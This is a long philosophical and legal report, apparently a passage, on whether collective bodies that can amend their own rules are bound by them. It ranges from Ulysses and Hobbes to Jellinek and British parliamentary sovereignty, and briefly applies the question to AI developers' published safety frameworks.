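# Self-binding by collective bodies that can amend their own rules

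## What it means for a body to bind itself

Self-binding is an act by which an agent tries to restrict its own later choices. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes does this, and a parliament that passes a law against its own future borrowing does roughly the same. But the parliament can usually still legally change the law, as can a committee or company board that adopts a rule for itself. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such a body is bound at all, and in what sense.

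The usual starting point is Ulysses, or Odysseus. In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe tells him that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he tells his men to tie him upright to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. Then he stops their ears with wax. When the singing starts, he frowns to signal that they should free him, but two of them tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

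A rope and a crew restrain Ulysses. The rope holds his body whatever anyone thinks about it, but the sailors could untie it, and he is their captain. He stays bound because they follow his earlier order instead of the one he gives at the mast. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story they know because he has warned them which of his orders will come from the song. Spinoza, whom Jon Elster quotes in a book with the same title, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), drew a political moral from this. He wrote that a king's fundamental laws are his permanent decrees, so his ministers obey him completely when they refuse a later command that contravenes them.

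If the captain had simply reconsidered, free of any enchantment, and his latest order replaced his earlier ones, the crew would have no grounds for refusing him. His instruction to ignore later orders was itself only an order, and he would have withdrawn it. Parliaments and boards are ordinarily in this position, because the people who carry out their rules answer to them and their latest valid decision prevails.

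### Amending, releasing and succeeding

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* lays out his system. A person has a claim that someone else do something if and only if that other person has a duty to her to do it. A person has a power if she can change her own or someone else's claims, duties or other legal or moral standing. Someone who lacks such a power has a disability.

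*Amending power* is a power in Hohfeld's sense, the legal ability to change or repeal a rule, including a rule about oneself. *Release* ends a requirement by the consent of whoever is entitled to its performance. A landowner who invites a neighbour in releases him from his duty to keep off her land. People confuse the two because both can end a requirement, but normally the rule-maker can amend and the person owed the duty can release. When a body adopts a rule for itself and owes its performance to nobody else, the same people can do both. Thomas Hobbes thought this was enough to show that such a body is not bound.

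*Successors* are the people who later hold the offices of the body that made the commitment. In *Institutional commitments and democracy*, Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) quotes the political scientist Terry Moe's point that a governing party in a parliamentary system can make a deal with its supporters today and renege tomorrow, because its authority to make law is supreme. The party also cannot commit future governments, because they will have the same authority. Sánchez-Cuenca calls a commitment reflexive when people commit themselves and transitive when they commit others. A parliament's promise about the next twenty years is formally reflexive, since the parliament remains the same institution, but largely transitive in practice, since other people will be sitting in it.

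### How a board differs from Ulysses

A collective body acts by votes. "The board decided" means that enough members voted the same way under a rule for counting their votes, and without such a rule there is no board to decide anything. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) takes up Stephen Holmes's defence of constitutions, which rests on this fact. Holmes argues that individuals become a collective agent only when they settle on a common decision procedure, and that they cannot reach decisions of substance if the procedure is constantly open to renegotiation. He concludes that the founders have to protect the procedure against easy change.

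Jeremy Waldron answered that settling on a procedure is not yet precommitment, the usual word for self-binding in this literature. A procedure allows any decision that follows the proper steps, whatever its content, while precommitment is supposed to rule out particular decisions. The distinction matters for a body that can amend its own rules because one of those rules governs how to change the rest. An ordinary amendment rule applies in the same way to every change, so the number of votes that adopted a restraint is also enough to remove it.

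Waldron had two further objections, both based on differences between a political community and Ulysses. First, Ulysses has good reason to side with his earlier self, because he was calm then and will be out of his mind later. Earlier and later majorities usually don't differ in this way. People disagree in good faith, the distribution of views shifts, and there is no reason to treat the earlier distribution as what the community really thinks. Waldron added that a compulsory delay would deal with a passing panic. Second, Ulysses' crew carry out a precise instruction, whereas judges who apply a constitutional principle have to interpret it, and so they decide things that the founders did not.

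Kis accepts both differences but rejects the conclusion. He argues that even fully rational and public-spirited people have reason to commit themselves to one procedure over its rivals if it is more likely to allow correct decisions. That seems right, but it supports fixing a procedure much more than it supports a restraint that the existing procedure can undo at any time.

Even one person can find it hard to know which self to trust. Verbeek, in *Rational Self-Commitment*, imagines a modern Ulysses who decides on his way home from the office to walk past a bar called the Sirens, because he distrusts the judgement he will have once his friends call him over. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent but foresees that in a few years he will seek their company. It would be silly of Mark to swear off girls now, because what is good for him will change and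 he has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse. A board that expects to change its mind may be in either position, and its members may well disagree about which.

### Four senses of "bound"

A body can be "bound" in several senses, and one can hold without the others, so it helps to name them separately. The four categories below are this report's own, but they draw on familiar ideas, including Hohfeld's disabilities, the philosophy of promising, the legal principle that a rule stands until somebody repeals it, and the distinction in political science between removing an option and attaching a penalty to it.

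An agent is *disabled* when a contrary act would have no legal effect. If a woman sells her bicycle on Monday and signs it over to a second buyer on Tuesday, the second signature transfers nothing, because she no longer owns the bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the constitutional example of the United States Congress, which lacks the ability to impose on citizens a duty to kneel daily before a cross. A legal disability does not physically prevent anyone from acting. The woman can still sign the papers, and Congress could still print the text of a statute. Sánchez-Cuenca observes that rules are not physical devices, that people can always override them, and that they ultimately hold because people expect them to.

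An agent is *obliged to another* when someone else is entitled to the agent's performance and can refuse to release the agent. If a man promises a colleague a lift home, she can insist on the lift or release him from the promise, but he cannot release himself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes, described the person who receives a promise as having "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the other's will in that one matter. David Owens, in the same tradition, thinks people often want this authority for its own sake, apart from any interest in knowing what the other person will do.

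An agent is *bound until repeal* when a rule governs its conduct until someone changes the rule by the proper steps. For example, a tennis club's committee closes the courts at nine in the evening. The committee can pick another hour at its next meeting, but until it does, everyone, including committee members, has to be off the courts at nine.

Finally, an agent is *deterred* when it may reverse itself but would lose something by doing so. Sánchez-Cuenca's example is a weak-willed man who wants to lose weight and signs a paper letting his boss cut his wage by 5 per cent for every extra kilo he gains in a month. The *reversal cost* is everything the agent loses by amending or breaking its commitment, which for a collective body means time, votes, money or trust. Deterrence depends a good deal on who controls the reversal cost. If the dieter can tear up the paper whenever he likes, the threat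 of a wage cut does little to deter him.

A promise can bind in one of these senses without binding in another. The man who promised the lift is obliged to his colleague, but he is still able to drive off alone, and no court will treat his departure as void. He need not be deterred either. If the colleague is leaving the firm tomorrow and will never mention it to anyone, he may suffer nothing for breaking his word, but she is still entitled to the lift. Someone who announces to her friends that she will run a marathon doesn't owe it to them and can drop the plan without wronging anybody, yet the prospect of embarrassment may get her to the starting line. An argument that a promise fails to bind in one sense therefore doesn't show that it fails to bind in the others.

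### The seven-member board

A company's seven-member board might resolve never to release a product above a stated hazard level without a stated safeguard. Any four members could amend the resolution.

The word "never" doesn't raise the number of votes needed to repeal the resolution. If all seven members supported it, four must change their minds or be replaced by opponents before it can be repealed. If it passed five to two, two changes are enough, and if it passed four to three, one is enough.

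The resolution does not disable the board, because four members can repeal it and then vote to release the product, and both votes are valid. As it stands, it also does not oblige the board to anyone else, since the board has promised nothing to outsiders. It does bind until it is repealed, so a chief executive who ships the product before then has broken it. Whether it deters the board from reversing itself depends on facts that the example leaves open. If the resolution is secret, reversal takes an extra vote and perhaps an uncomfortable meeting. If customers and insurers have read it and relied on it, reversal may have serious consequences for the board.

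Academic definitions of commitment disagree about whether this board has committed itself. Elster's definition, as Verbeek reports it, requires that the agent's earlier act leave it with only some of the options it would otherwise have had, and that binding itself be easier and less burdensome than what it would later prefer to do. Four votes could release the dangerous product before the resolution, and four votes can still release it now through an amendment. The board has as many options as before, so it has not committed itself by Elster's test. Sánchez-Cuenca uses a broader definition, under which an agent can also commit itself by making an option more burdensome without removing it. By that test, the board has committed itself to the extent that reversing the resolution is burdensome.

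He also distinguishes committing oneself to keep a rule from being committed by what the rule requires, a difference that the phrase "adopting a rule" tends to blur. A government that writes Sunday closing into the constitution, where repeal takes a two-thirds majority and a referendum, has committed itself to keep the rule, but the rule restrains only shopkeepers. If it entrenches a ban on subsidies to public enterprises, it is committed in both ways, because the ban restrains the government itself. The seven-member board's resolution restrains the board's own conduct, but nothing commits the board to keeping the resolution.

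Sánchez-Cuenca argues that the conditions that make a commitment hard to break also make it hard to adopt, so the easiest commitments to make are the least credible. He cites the US Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, under which Congress was to balance the budget by 1991. Congress changed the schedule of cuts in 1987, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion. The act had weaknesses besides Congress's power to amend it, since it exempted some crucial programmes and provided for cuts only when the deficit missed its target by a wide margin.

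A board might try to rely on its own plans. Verbeek thinks that a decision, even with no physical constraint or penalty behind it, gives a rational agent reason to leave the matter closed unless new information turns up. That reason is real, and directors who dislike reopening settled business may feel it. But he also says that a plan does not make deviation impossible. If a genuine decision removed the rejected option, he points out, simply deciding would cure weakness of will. A board has difficulty relying on its plans because its own members judge whether new information is good enough to reopen a matter, and any four of them can find that it is.

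Bodies that want more than this generally have to give something up. Brookings (2016) ranks the devices politicians use to commit themselves to a policy. An independent central bank is at the strong end, a clear target against which others can judge the policy is in the middle, and formal public advice is at the loose end. Such devices require politicians to give up some of their power willingly, and they risk tying policy too tightly to one goal. The board has given up no power so far. It could do so with one change to the arrangement, such as requiring six votes instead of four for an amendment, or giving someone outside the company a veto.

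AI developers write rules with much the same structure. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers call for which safeguards. It typically lists capabilities that would make a model hazardous, such as real help with building a biological weapon, and the protections the company commits to having in place before it releases, or in some cases further develops, a model with those capabilities. The company writes the document, and changes are normally approved inside the company too, by the chief executive, other senior executives, the board of directors, or some combination of these. Outsiders may comment but ordinarily have no vote. In one respect the company is less tightly bound than the seven-member board, because the executives who have to apply the safeguards are often among the people who propose or approve changes to them.

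## The argument that whoever can release itself is not bound

Someone who doubts that the seven-member board has bound itself will probably point out that four of its members can drop the resolution whenever they like. The resolution holds the board only for as long as the board wants it to, and a restraint like that hardly seems to be one. Lawyers and philosophers have reasoned this way about testators, kings, whole peoples and private individuals. Written out, the argument runs:

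1. To be bound by a requirement is to lack the power to end it at will.
2. Whoever is entitled to the performance of a requirement can end it by releasing the party that has to perform.
3. When an agent binds itself, the party that has to perform is also the party entitled to performance.
4. Therefore an agent that binds itself can end the requirement at will, and so it is not bound.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is about release, whereas a legislature that repeals a law uses its power to amend. Writers on the subject treat the two as interchangeable.

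### Hobbes on the sovereign

The classic statement of this argument is in chapter 26 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes holds that the sovereign, which may be one man or an assembly, is the only legislator in a state and is not subject to the laws it makes. Because it can repeal any law that troubles it, it was already free of that law before the repeal, since "he is free, that can be free when he will". Hobbes adds that nobody can be bound to himself, because whoever can bind can release, and so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound".

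Hobbes's remark about being free at will depends only on the power to repeal. If it is right, a rule-maker is free from any rule it can change, whoever the rule was meant to protect. His remark about being bound to oneself is narrower, because it covers only someone who is bound to himself "onely". A sovereign who had promised something to his subjects would be bound to them as well, so Hobbes has to show that no such promise exists.

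In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (Jonathan Bennett's modernised version, 2007), Hobbes argues that a new sovereign has nobody to make a covenant with. The multitude as a whole cannot be the other party, because it isn't a single person until it has a sovereign. Separate covenants with each man would be void, because every subject has authorised whatever the sovereign does, so anything he complained of as a breach would be his own act. Hobbes thinks people see this easily when the sovereign is an assembly, since nobody supposes that the people of Rome made a covenant with the Romans to rule on certain conditions.

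For Hobbes, premise 3 rests on a theory of how states come into being that few other bodies could use. A company's suppliers have not authorised everything its board does, and if the board has the company sign a contract with one of them, the company owes that supplier the money. Hobbes's argument applies to the board's resolution only because the board addressed it to itself.

Two other passages in Hobbes fit badly with the claim that the sovereign was free before he repealed anything. In chapter 26 he says that only a new law forbidding the execution of an old one can abrogate it. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he allows a subject to sue the sovereign over a debt, a piece of land or a penalty if the sovereign's demand rests on an existing law. The sovereign appoints the judges, but by relying on the law he has declared that he wants no more than it gives him, so he can lose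 under a law he could have repealed. If he instead takes the land by virtue of his power, the subject has no case.

Hobbes might reply that an old law is in force only because the present sovereign lets it stand. He does hold that the legislator is the person whose authority keeps a law in force, whoever first made it, and that a ruler's silence can be a sign of consent. This reply is somewhat plausible for a monarch, because the person breaking the law is also the one whose silence upheld it, and his breach may show that he no longer wills it. But an assembly wills things by voting, so its chairman, or even most of its members, may ignore a rule without the assembly having repealed it. Hobbes applies his argument to both monarchs and assemblies, but it is much weaker for assemblies.

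He also saw that a legislator can escape a law without repealing it. Every law needs interpretation, he says, and the legislator can undo any knot in a law by finding out its purpose or by giving it whatever purpose he likes, as Alexander cut the Gordian knot. A body with the final authority to interpret its own rule may therefore never need to repeal it.

### A Roman will, Bodin's contracts and Rousseau's citizens

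The argument was old when Hobbes used it. A passage in the *Digest* (32.22), the collection of Roman legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, concerns a man who writes at the start of his will that anyone to whom he leaves two legacies is to receive only one. He then knowingly leaves several to the same person. His later wish prevails, because nobody can make a law for himself that forbids him to depart from an earlier wish. A legatee has no claim on the estate while the testator is alive, so the testator needs no one's consent to change his will.

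Under the same passage, however, the extra legacies are due only if the testator expressly says that he has changed his mind and wants the legatee to have them all. He can always undo his instruction, but until he does, it governs the gifts he makes.

Jean Bodin, a French jurist whose work shaped the modern European idea of sovereignty, took up the argument in book 1, chapter 8 of his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576). Bodin says a man can receive a law from someone else but cannot by nature give one to himself, any more than he can command himself to do something that depends on his own will. He cites a Roman rule that no obligation can exist if its force depends on the will of the person promising. He also compares the king to the pope, who according to the canon lawyers can never tie his own hands, and concludes that the king is not subject to his own laws.

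Bodin warns readers not to confuse the sovereign's laws with his contracts. A law depends on the will of the sovereign, who can bind his subjects by it but not himself. A contract between a prince and his subjects binds both sides, and neither may depart from it to the other's harm without the other's consent. Likewise, he says, a king who promises himself to keep a law is not bound, but he is bound if he makes the promise to another prince or a subject who has an interest in his keeping it.

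Bodin can accept the argument about a king's own laws and still hold that kings have obligations, because premise 3 is false of a contract, where the other party is entitled to performance. To explain why a contract binds a king, who has no earthly superior, Bodin relies on divine and natural law, which require the king to keep his word and which the king cannot repeal. A company's case is simpler, because a court it does not control can hold it to its contracts. But laws and contracts can be hard to tell apart. A king who exempts a town from a tax in return for a payment has made a law and, it seems, also a contract.

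In book 1, chapter 7 of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau applies the argument to a people that governs itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* reports that he accepts the maxim that commitments to oneself do not bind, but argues that a citizen can still owe duties to the sovereign because each citizen is only a part of it. Rousseau concludes that because the sovereign as a whole cannot owe anything to itself, no fundamental law can bind the people as a body, not even the social contract. He says the people can bind itself to foreigners, however, since towards them it is a single individual like any other.

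Rousseau's point about parts and wholes applies to any body that votes. The board may be able to release itself, but a director who voted for the resolution and now regrets it needs three colleagues to agree with her.

### Duties to oneself

In 1959 the American philosopher Marcus Singer used the argument to show that nobody can have a duty to himself. Daniel Muñoz quotes Singer's three premises in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020): if one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against him; whoever has such a right can give it up and release him; and no one can release himself from an obligation. Singer's third premise amounts to premise 1 of the argument in this section, that a bound party lacks the power to end the requirement at will.

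According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, Singer thought people speak metaphorically when they talk of owing things to themselves. On his view, someone who says she owes herself a holiday means that she has every right to one and would be foolish not to go, and a promise to oneself is just a firm resolve. If he is right, the board's resolution is an emphatic statement of what it currently intends.

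The most popular reply is to deny premise 2. Followers of Kant hold that no one can waive duties to oneself, such as the duty of self-respect, because they don't come from an agreement. Muñoz objects that such duties look more like moral advice, since the mark of a duty is that someone may demand its performance. Even if the Kantian reply survives this objection, it is little help to a body that wants to bind itself, because although a board may well have duties it can't waive, it would have them whether or not it passed a resolution.

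Paul Schofield argues on different grounds that some duties to oneself cannot be waived. On his view, a young smoker owes it to her later self not to ruin her lungs, and she cannot waive that duty now because she does not yet occupy her later self's perspective. Muñoz answers that this would make it wrong to have one's wisdom teeth out, since the patient in the chair is also a later self who has not yet consented to the pain. A board can repeal a rule today without its later members' consent, and the repeal will have taken effect by the time they take office. That remains true even if the later members really are other people, the feature that may make Schofield's idea seem better suited to a board.

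Muñoz himself denies premise 1. He follows the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued against Hobbes that a law that applies to everyone also applies to the sovereign until the sovereign repeals it. Someone who can free herself can still be bound until she does so. For example, a student enrolled in a class must attend until she signs the form to drop it. Similarly, a door can be locked even if it would unlock itself as soon as anyone tried the handle.

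He tests Hobbes's dictum as a principle of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊ stands for "it is permissible that", the dictum becomes ◊◊p → ◊p: whatever it is permissible to make permissible is permissible already. Muñoz's counterexample is a state that forbids birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exception. There are three situations to compare:

- In the first, a man has not petitioned and does not bake.
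- In the second, he has petitioned successfully and does not bake.
- In the third, he has petitioned successfully and bakes.

The law in the first situation permits the second, and the law in the second permits the third. But the law in the first does not permit the third, because nobody may bake without an exception, so the principle fails. The seven-member board is in the same position, with a repeal in place of the petition and the hazardous product in place of the cake. It may repeal its resolution and then release the product, but it may not release the product while the resolution stands.

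This reply suits a voting body even better than it suits a person. When someone acts against a promise to herself, it can be hard to tell whether she has broken it or released herself from it. A board repeals a rule by a vote at a meeting on a particular date, so anyone who acted against the rule the week before broke it.

But Muñoz concedes that a duty that can be waived at will may give no reason to comply with it. A sovereign who wants free sandwiches can legislate that sovereigns eat free, and a law against littering gives him a reason only against littering without first changing the law. Muñoz explains this with a principle he calls Stability, which says that the force of a reason not to do something cannot depend on one's not doing it. If people who choose to harm themselves thereby consent to the harm, their duty not to harm themselves disappears as soon as they make that choice.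 He compares this to a promise to drive a friend home from the airport when the friend would gladly release the driver. The driver has a reason not to leave the friend stranded without asking to be released, but the promise alone gives him no reason to make the trip.

The concession holds for the board as a whole if repeal is quick and has no drawbacks. A majority that wants to release the product then has reason to vote twice, and the resolution itself gives it no reason to hold back. The chief executive, however, cannot repeal the resolution. It stays in force whatever she decides, so it passes Muñoz's test and can give her a reason to comply. Since a board acts mostly through people in her position, this considerably limits how much the concession matters.

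Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, also denies premise 1 but thinks Muñoz conceded too much. If a duty gave no reason to comply, Schaab argues, we could not blame anyone for violating it, because it makes no sense to blame a person for something he had sufficient reason to do. Schaab imagines a painter, Francis, who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous older brother has ridiculed it, and who later blames himself. The self-blame seems apt, and it would be hard to explain if destroying the painting had also released him from the duty to preserve it. The airport promise lapses if the driver asks beforehand and the friend agrees, but not just because the driver fails to turn up.

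Schaab mainly argues that releasing oneself from a duty is harder than it looks. Schaab discusses the view of Yuliya Kanygina, who contrasts a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado with a leading scientist who does the same after careful thought. In Kanygina's view, only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to risk her health. Schaab's own account ties duties to roles. If a man owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper, only considerations that matter to him as a philosopher can waive the duty, so a wish to play video games cannot. Schofield had compared a person under a waivable duty to a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab answers that this comparison makes release look too easy, and that even a prisoner with the keys is restrained to some degree.

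The difficulty of self-release carries over less well to a voting body. Under an ordinary amendment rule, four votes cast out of bravado repeal the resolution just as four considered votes would. A board could try to reproduce Schaab's roles by requiring a safety committee's consent to any change. But the board can usually abolish that committee by an ordinary vote, whereas the philosopher cannot abolish his standpoint as a philosopher by wanting to play a game. A body that wants release to be difficult has to write notice periods or larger majorities into its rules, and it may be able to amend those as well.

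### Jellinek's theory and the *Wimbledon*

Nineteenth-century public lawyers faced the same problem with the state. If law comes from the state's will, it is hard to see how any law could bind the state. The legal scholar Georg Jellinek (1851–1911) answered that the state creates law for itself by limiting its own will. He worked out the theory for treaties in 1880 and extended it in his *General Theory of the State* (1900). In his theory, a state that issues a statute commands its subjects and also promises them that its officials will apply the statute while it remains in force. When it ratifies a treaty, it limits its will towards other states. Jellinek considered this compatible with sovereignty, because he defined a sovereign state as one that only its own will can bind.

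His critics said such a limit lasts only as long as the will behind it. The German lawyer Heinrich Triepel argued in 1899 that a state that had bound itself by its will alone could unbind itself the same way. He traced international law instead to a common will that several states form together and none can undo alone. The French jurist Léon Duguit held that a limit the state sets for itself, and can move or remove, is no limit. He thought the real limit came from social solidarity, people's dependence on one another, which gives rise to rules that no state has made.

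Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, went further and rejected the idea that the state has a will that exists before the law. In his view, the state is the legal order itself, which lawyers describe as if it were a person. Its duties come from norms, and the norm that agreements must be kept cannot get its force from an agreement. This is a problem for Triepel too, because he has to explain why one state cannot withdraw its share of the common will.

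Jellinek partly answered the charge that the state could release itself from its legal limits. He said that a state may change any particular law, but it must have some legal order and cannot lawfully choose to have none. This seems right, and it means that officials must apply the law as it stands and that any changes must be made legally. But it places hardly any limit on what the changes may be.

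The Permanent Court of International Justice, set up under the League of Nations, faced a practical version of the dispute in its first judgment, in 1923. In 1921 Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, pass through the Kiel Canal with munitions for Poland. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, and its neutrality orders banned the transit of arms. But the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued that the treaty could not have taken away its right as a sovereign state to remain neutral.

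The Court ruled against Germany by nine votes to three. It declined to regard a state as abandoning its sovereignty when it agrees by treaty to do something or refrain from doing it. Such a treaty restricts how the state may exercise its sovereign rights, but the right to make one is itself an attribute of sovereignty. The Court also held that one state's neutrality order could not prevail over the treaty, and ordered Germany to pay compensation.

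Germany could rewrite its own neutrality orders, but it owed free passage to other states, which had not released it. This is Bodin's distinction between laws and contracts. The judgment shows that a sovereign state can be bound by treaty. But the Court assumed that treaties bind, so the judgment does not settle the argument between Jellinek and his critics about why they do. The Treaty of Versailles is also a poor example of a state freely limiting its own will, since Germany signed it under the threat of invasion. And the Court's reasoning does not show how a parliament or a board could be bound by a promise made only to itself.

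### Which senses of "bound" survive

The release argument shows that an ordinary rule does not disable a body that keeps an unrestricted power to amend. But the argument assumes that the body has this power, and does not show that it could never give it up. Hobbes thought that a sovereign could renounce or transfer sovereignty outright, but that if he kept it, any grant that left him unable to protect his subjects was void. A. V. Dicey and H. L. A. Hart, among others, have discussed at length whether a parliament can give up some of its power and keep the rest.

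The argument also shows that a body does not take on an obligation to anyone else just by adopting a rule for itself, because no other party is involved. It does not apply to contracts and treaties, where premise 3 is false and another party can refuse to release the body.

A body that can repeal a rule can still be bound by it until it does so. Premise 1 rules this out by equating having the power to end a requirement with having used it, and Cohen's reply to Hobbes seems decisive against that step. The bond is modest. It settles what officers and individual members must do until then, but it may give a majority that is ready to repeal the rule no reason to keep it.

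A body that has the power to repeal a rule can also be deterred from doing so by the consequences. Hobbes himself called civil laws artificial chains, weak in their own nature, which hold because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult. He was writing about subjects, who face punishment, but a board that would lose its customers by repealing a rule has a similar reason to keep it.

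## Whether a parliament can limit later parliaments

The British Parliament is lawyers' usual example when they ask whether a sovereign can give up part of its power and keep the rest, because it has no written constitution above it. Dicey's *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885) gives the standard account. Parliament (the monarch, the House of Lords and the House of Commons acting together) can make or repeal any law, and no court can set its Acts aside. Dicey concluded that no Parliament can bind its successors. OxPol, a politics blog at the University of Oxford, quotes him as saying that Parliaments had tried to "tie the hands of their successors" but that "the endeavour has always ended in failure".

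The Bill of Rights of 1689 declares that the rights in it shall be law "for ever". Under the traditional doctrine, a later Parliament can still repeal it, even without mentioning it. If a new Act contradicts an old one, the courts apply the new one. Lawyers call this implied repeal. Young (2023), in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, imagines an Act that gives women a right to equal pay and a later Act that pays male firefighters more than female ones. Under the ordinary rule of implied repeal, the male firefighters would get the higher pay.

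*Abdicating and limiting Parliament's sovereignty* (Goldsworthy, 2010) describes a dilemma. Either Parliament cannot limit its own authority, in which case there is already one thing it cannot do, or it can, in which case its authority is unlimited now but may not remain so.

### Continuing and self-embracing sovereignty

The most influential treatment of the puzzle is in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart thinks "unlimited power" is ambiguous. A legislature has *continuing sovereignty* if it is unlimited at every moment of its existence, and so cannot limit its later self. It has *self-embracing sovereignty* if its unlimited power includes the power to limit itself for good. A legislature can use this second kind of power to the full only once, because doing so gives the power up.

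Hart compares these with two ideas of an omnipotent God, one who has the same powers at every moment and therefore cannot reduce them, and one who can destroy his own omnipotence. The familiar version of the problem is whether God can make a stone too heavy for him to lift. If he cannot, there is something he cannot make, and if he can, there could be something he cannot lift. In 1955 the philosopher J. L. Mackie drew the same comparison between God and parliaments and concluded that no continuing institution can be sovereign in every sense at once.

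A parliament therefore cannot logically have both kinds of sovereignty, and Hart treats which kind it has as a question of fact. Every legal system has what he calls a rule of recognition, the rule its courts and officials use in practice to identify valid law. British courts accept that Parliament cannot protect its statutes from repeal, so Parliament's sovereignty is continuing. Hart regards this as one possible arrangement, whereas older writers had presented it as a necessity. If a country's judges accepted a different rule, its parliament could bind its successors.

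This seems to remove the puzzle, and it makes Dicey's rule much less general. The rule describes what British officials accept, so we can't infer from it alone whether a parliament elsewhere, let alone a committee or a company, can bind its successors.

Goldsworthy points out that continuing sovereignty also made it hard for constitutional lawyers to see how Britain's dominions, such as Canada and Australia, could ever become fully independent by lawful means, since Parliament could always take back what it had given. Section 4 of the Statute of Westminster 1931 provided that no future British Act would apply to a dominion without that dominion's request and consent. The judge Lord Sankey said in 1935 that Parliament could in theory repeal the section, but that this theory had no relation to realities. Hart suggests that the theory itself may be bad, or at least no better than the opposite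 one.

### Whether Parliament can change how it legislates

Dicey's critics mostly concede that Parliament cannot permanently prevent later parliaments from legislating on a subject. They ask whether it can make a *manner-and-form rule*, a rule about how a law must be passed rather than what it may say. For example, a Parliament might provide that only a two-thirds majority or a referendum can repeal its bill of rights. That would be *entrenchment*, making a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule of the same body.

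The best-known argument that a parliament cannot limit later parliaments is in H. W. R. Wade's *The Basis of Legal Sovereignty* (1955). British courts obey Acts of Parliament. Wade argued that no Act can have created this rule of obedience, because an Act has authority only if the courts already follow the rule. He inferred that no Act can change the rule either. It is a political fact on which the whole system of legislation rests, and it lasts as long as the judges keep to it. Since the rule is to obey the latest Act, judges will obey a repeal passed by one vote, even if an earlier Act required a two-thirds majority. Wade allowed that the rule can change, as it did when the judges accepted the new regime after the revolution of 1688, but he thought that any such change is a revolution in the legal sense, even if it happens quietly.

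Ivor Jennings had taken the opposite view to Wade's in *The Law and the Constitution* (1933). He argued that MPs cannot make law just by voting for something outside Parliament, because a bill becomes law only when the right bodies approve it in the right way. The rules that set these requirements are themselves law, so Parliament can change them. On this view, if Parliament requires a two-thirds majority to repeal a particular Act, a repeal bill that gets 51 per cent does not become an Act of Parliament, and the judges' duty to obey Acts, on which Wade relied, does not apply to it.

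The disagreement is about Wade's inference that, because no Act created the rule that courts obey Acts of Parliament, no Act can change it. The inference is weaker than it looks, because a rule that doesn't come from statute could still require judges to obey whatever Parliament enacts in the way it has most recently laid down. Whether British judges follow that rule or a simpler one depends on what they accept, and they have rarely had to choose. Wade was right that an Act cannot settle the matter just by announcing the answer, but that doesn't show that judges would refuse to accept the Act's answer.

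Hart sets out how a lawyer might lead a court towards Jennings's conclusion. Perhaps Parliament could abolish the House of Lords for good. Dicey himself thought that Parliament could end its own existence, so perhaps it could also transfer all its powers to another body, "say the Manchester Corporation". If so, it could presumably transfer a single power, such as the power to legislate on one subject, to a new body made up of itself and another party. In Hart's example, the other party is a trade union. Parliament fixes a minimum wage for engineers, provides that no bill on engineers' pay shall become law without the consent of the Engineers' Union, and protects that provision in the same way.

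Such an Act would do in practice almost everything that an Act fixing the wage "for ever" would do. Yet the courts would certainly ignore the words "for ever", while a lawyer could make a respectable case for the union's veto. Hart declines to say who is right. He thinks each step commands less assent than the one before, and that until a court decides there is "no answer—only answers". The doubtful step seems to be the one from giving up all of Parliament's power to giving up part of it. Dicey's rule is about the powers of later Parliaments, and there will be a later Parliament if the current one gives up only its power over engineers' pay, but not if it dissolves itself.

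Goldsworthy tries to say where such a series should stop by distinguishing procedural from full self-limitation. A parliament limits itself fully when it gives up the power to change some part of the law, and only procedurally when it prescribes steps that its successors must take but leaves them able to change any law. He can therefore accept some manner-and-form rules without giving up continuing sovereignty. A rule that later Parliaments must use express words to repeal an Act is clearly procedural, since a majority can still repeal the Act if it does so explicitly. The union's veto is clearly more than procedural, because it lets outsiders stop Parliament altogether.

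A two-thirds requirement is harder to classify. It looks like a rule of procedure, but it works like a ban for a 60 per cent majority, which cannot change the law whatever steps it follows. On this view, Parliament can make its successors notice what they are repealing, but it is doubtful that it can require more than a majority vote.

### The cases

Lawyers cite *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934) more often than any other English decision for Dicey's rule. An Act of 1919 set the compensation for land that public authorities took compulsorily, and provided that other Acts were to have effect subject to it. The Housing Act 1925 set lower compensation for land in slum-clearance schemes. A property company claimed the 1919 rate, arguing that this provision protected the 1919 Act from implied repeal. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim, and Lord Justice Maugham said that Parliament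 cannot bind itself as to the form of later legislation.

Parliament was certainly sovereign, so the case is directly relevant, but the court decided less than Maugham's sentence suggests. The 1919 Act did not require a special majority or a referendum to change it. The court only had to decide whether a later Act could override an earlier one without expressly repealing it.

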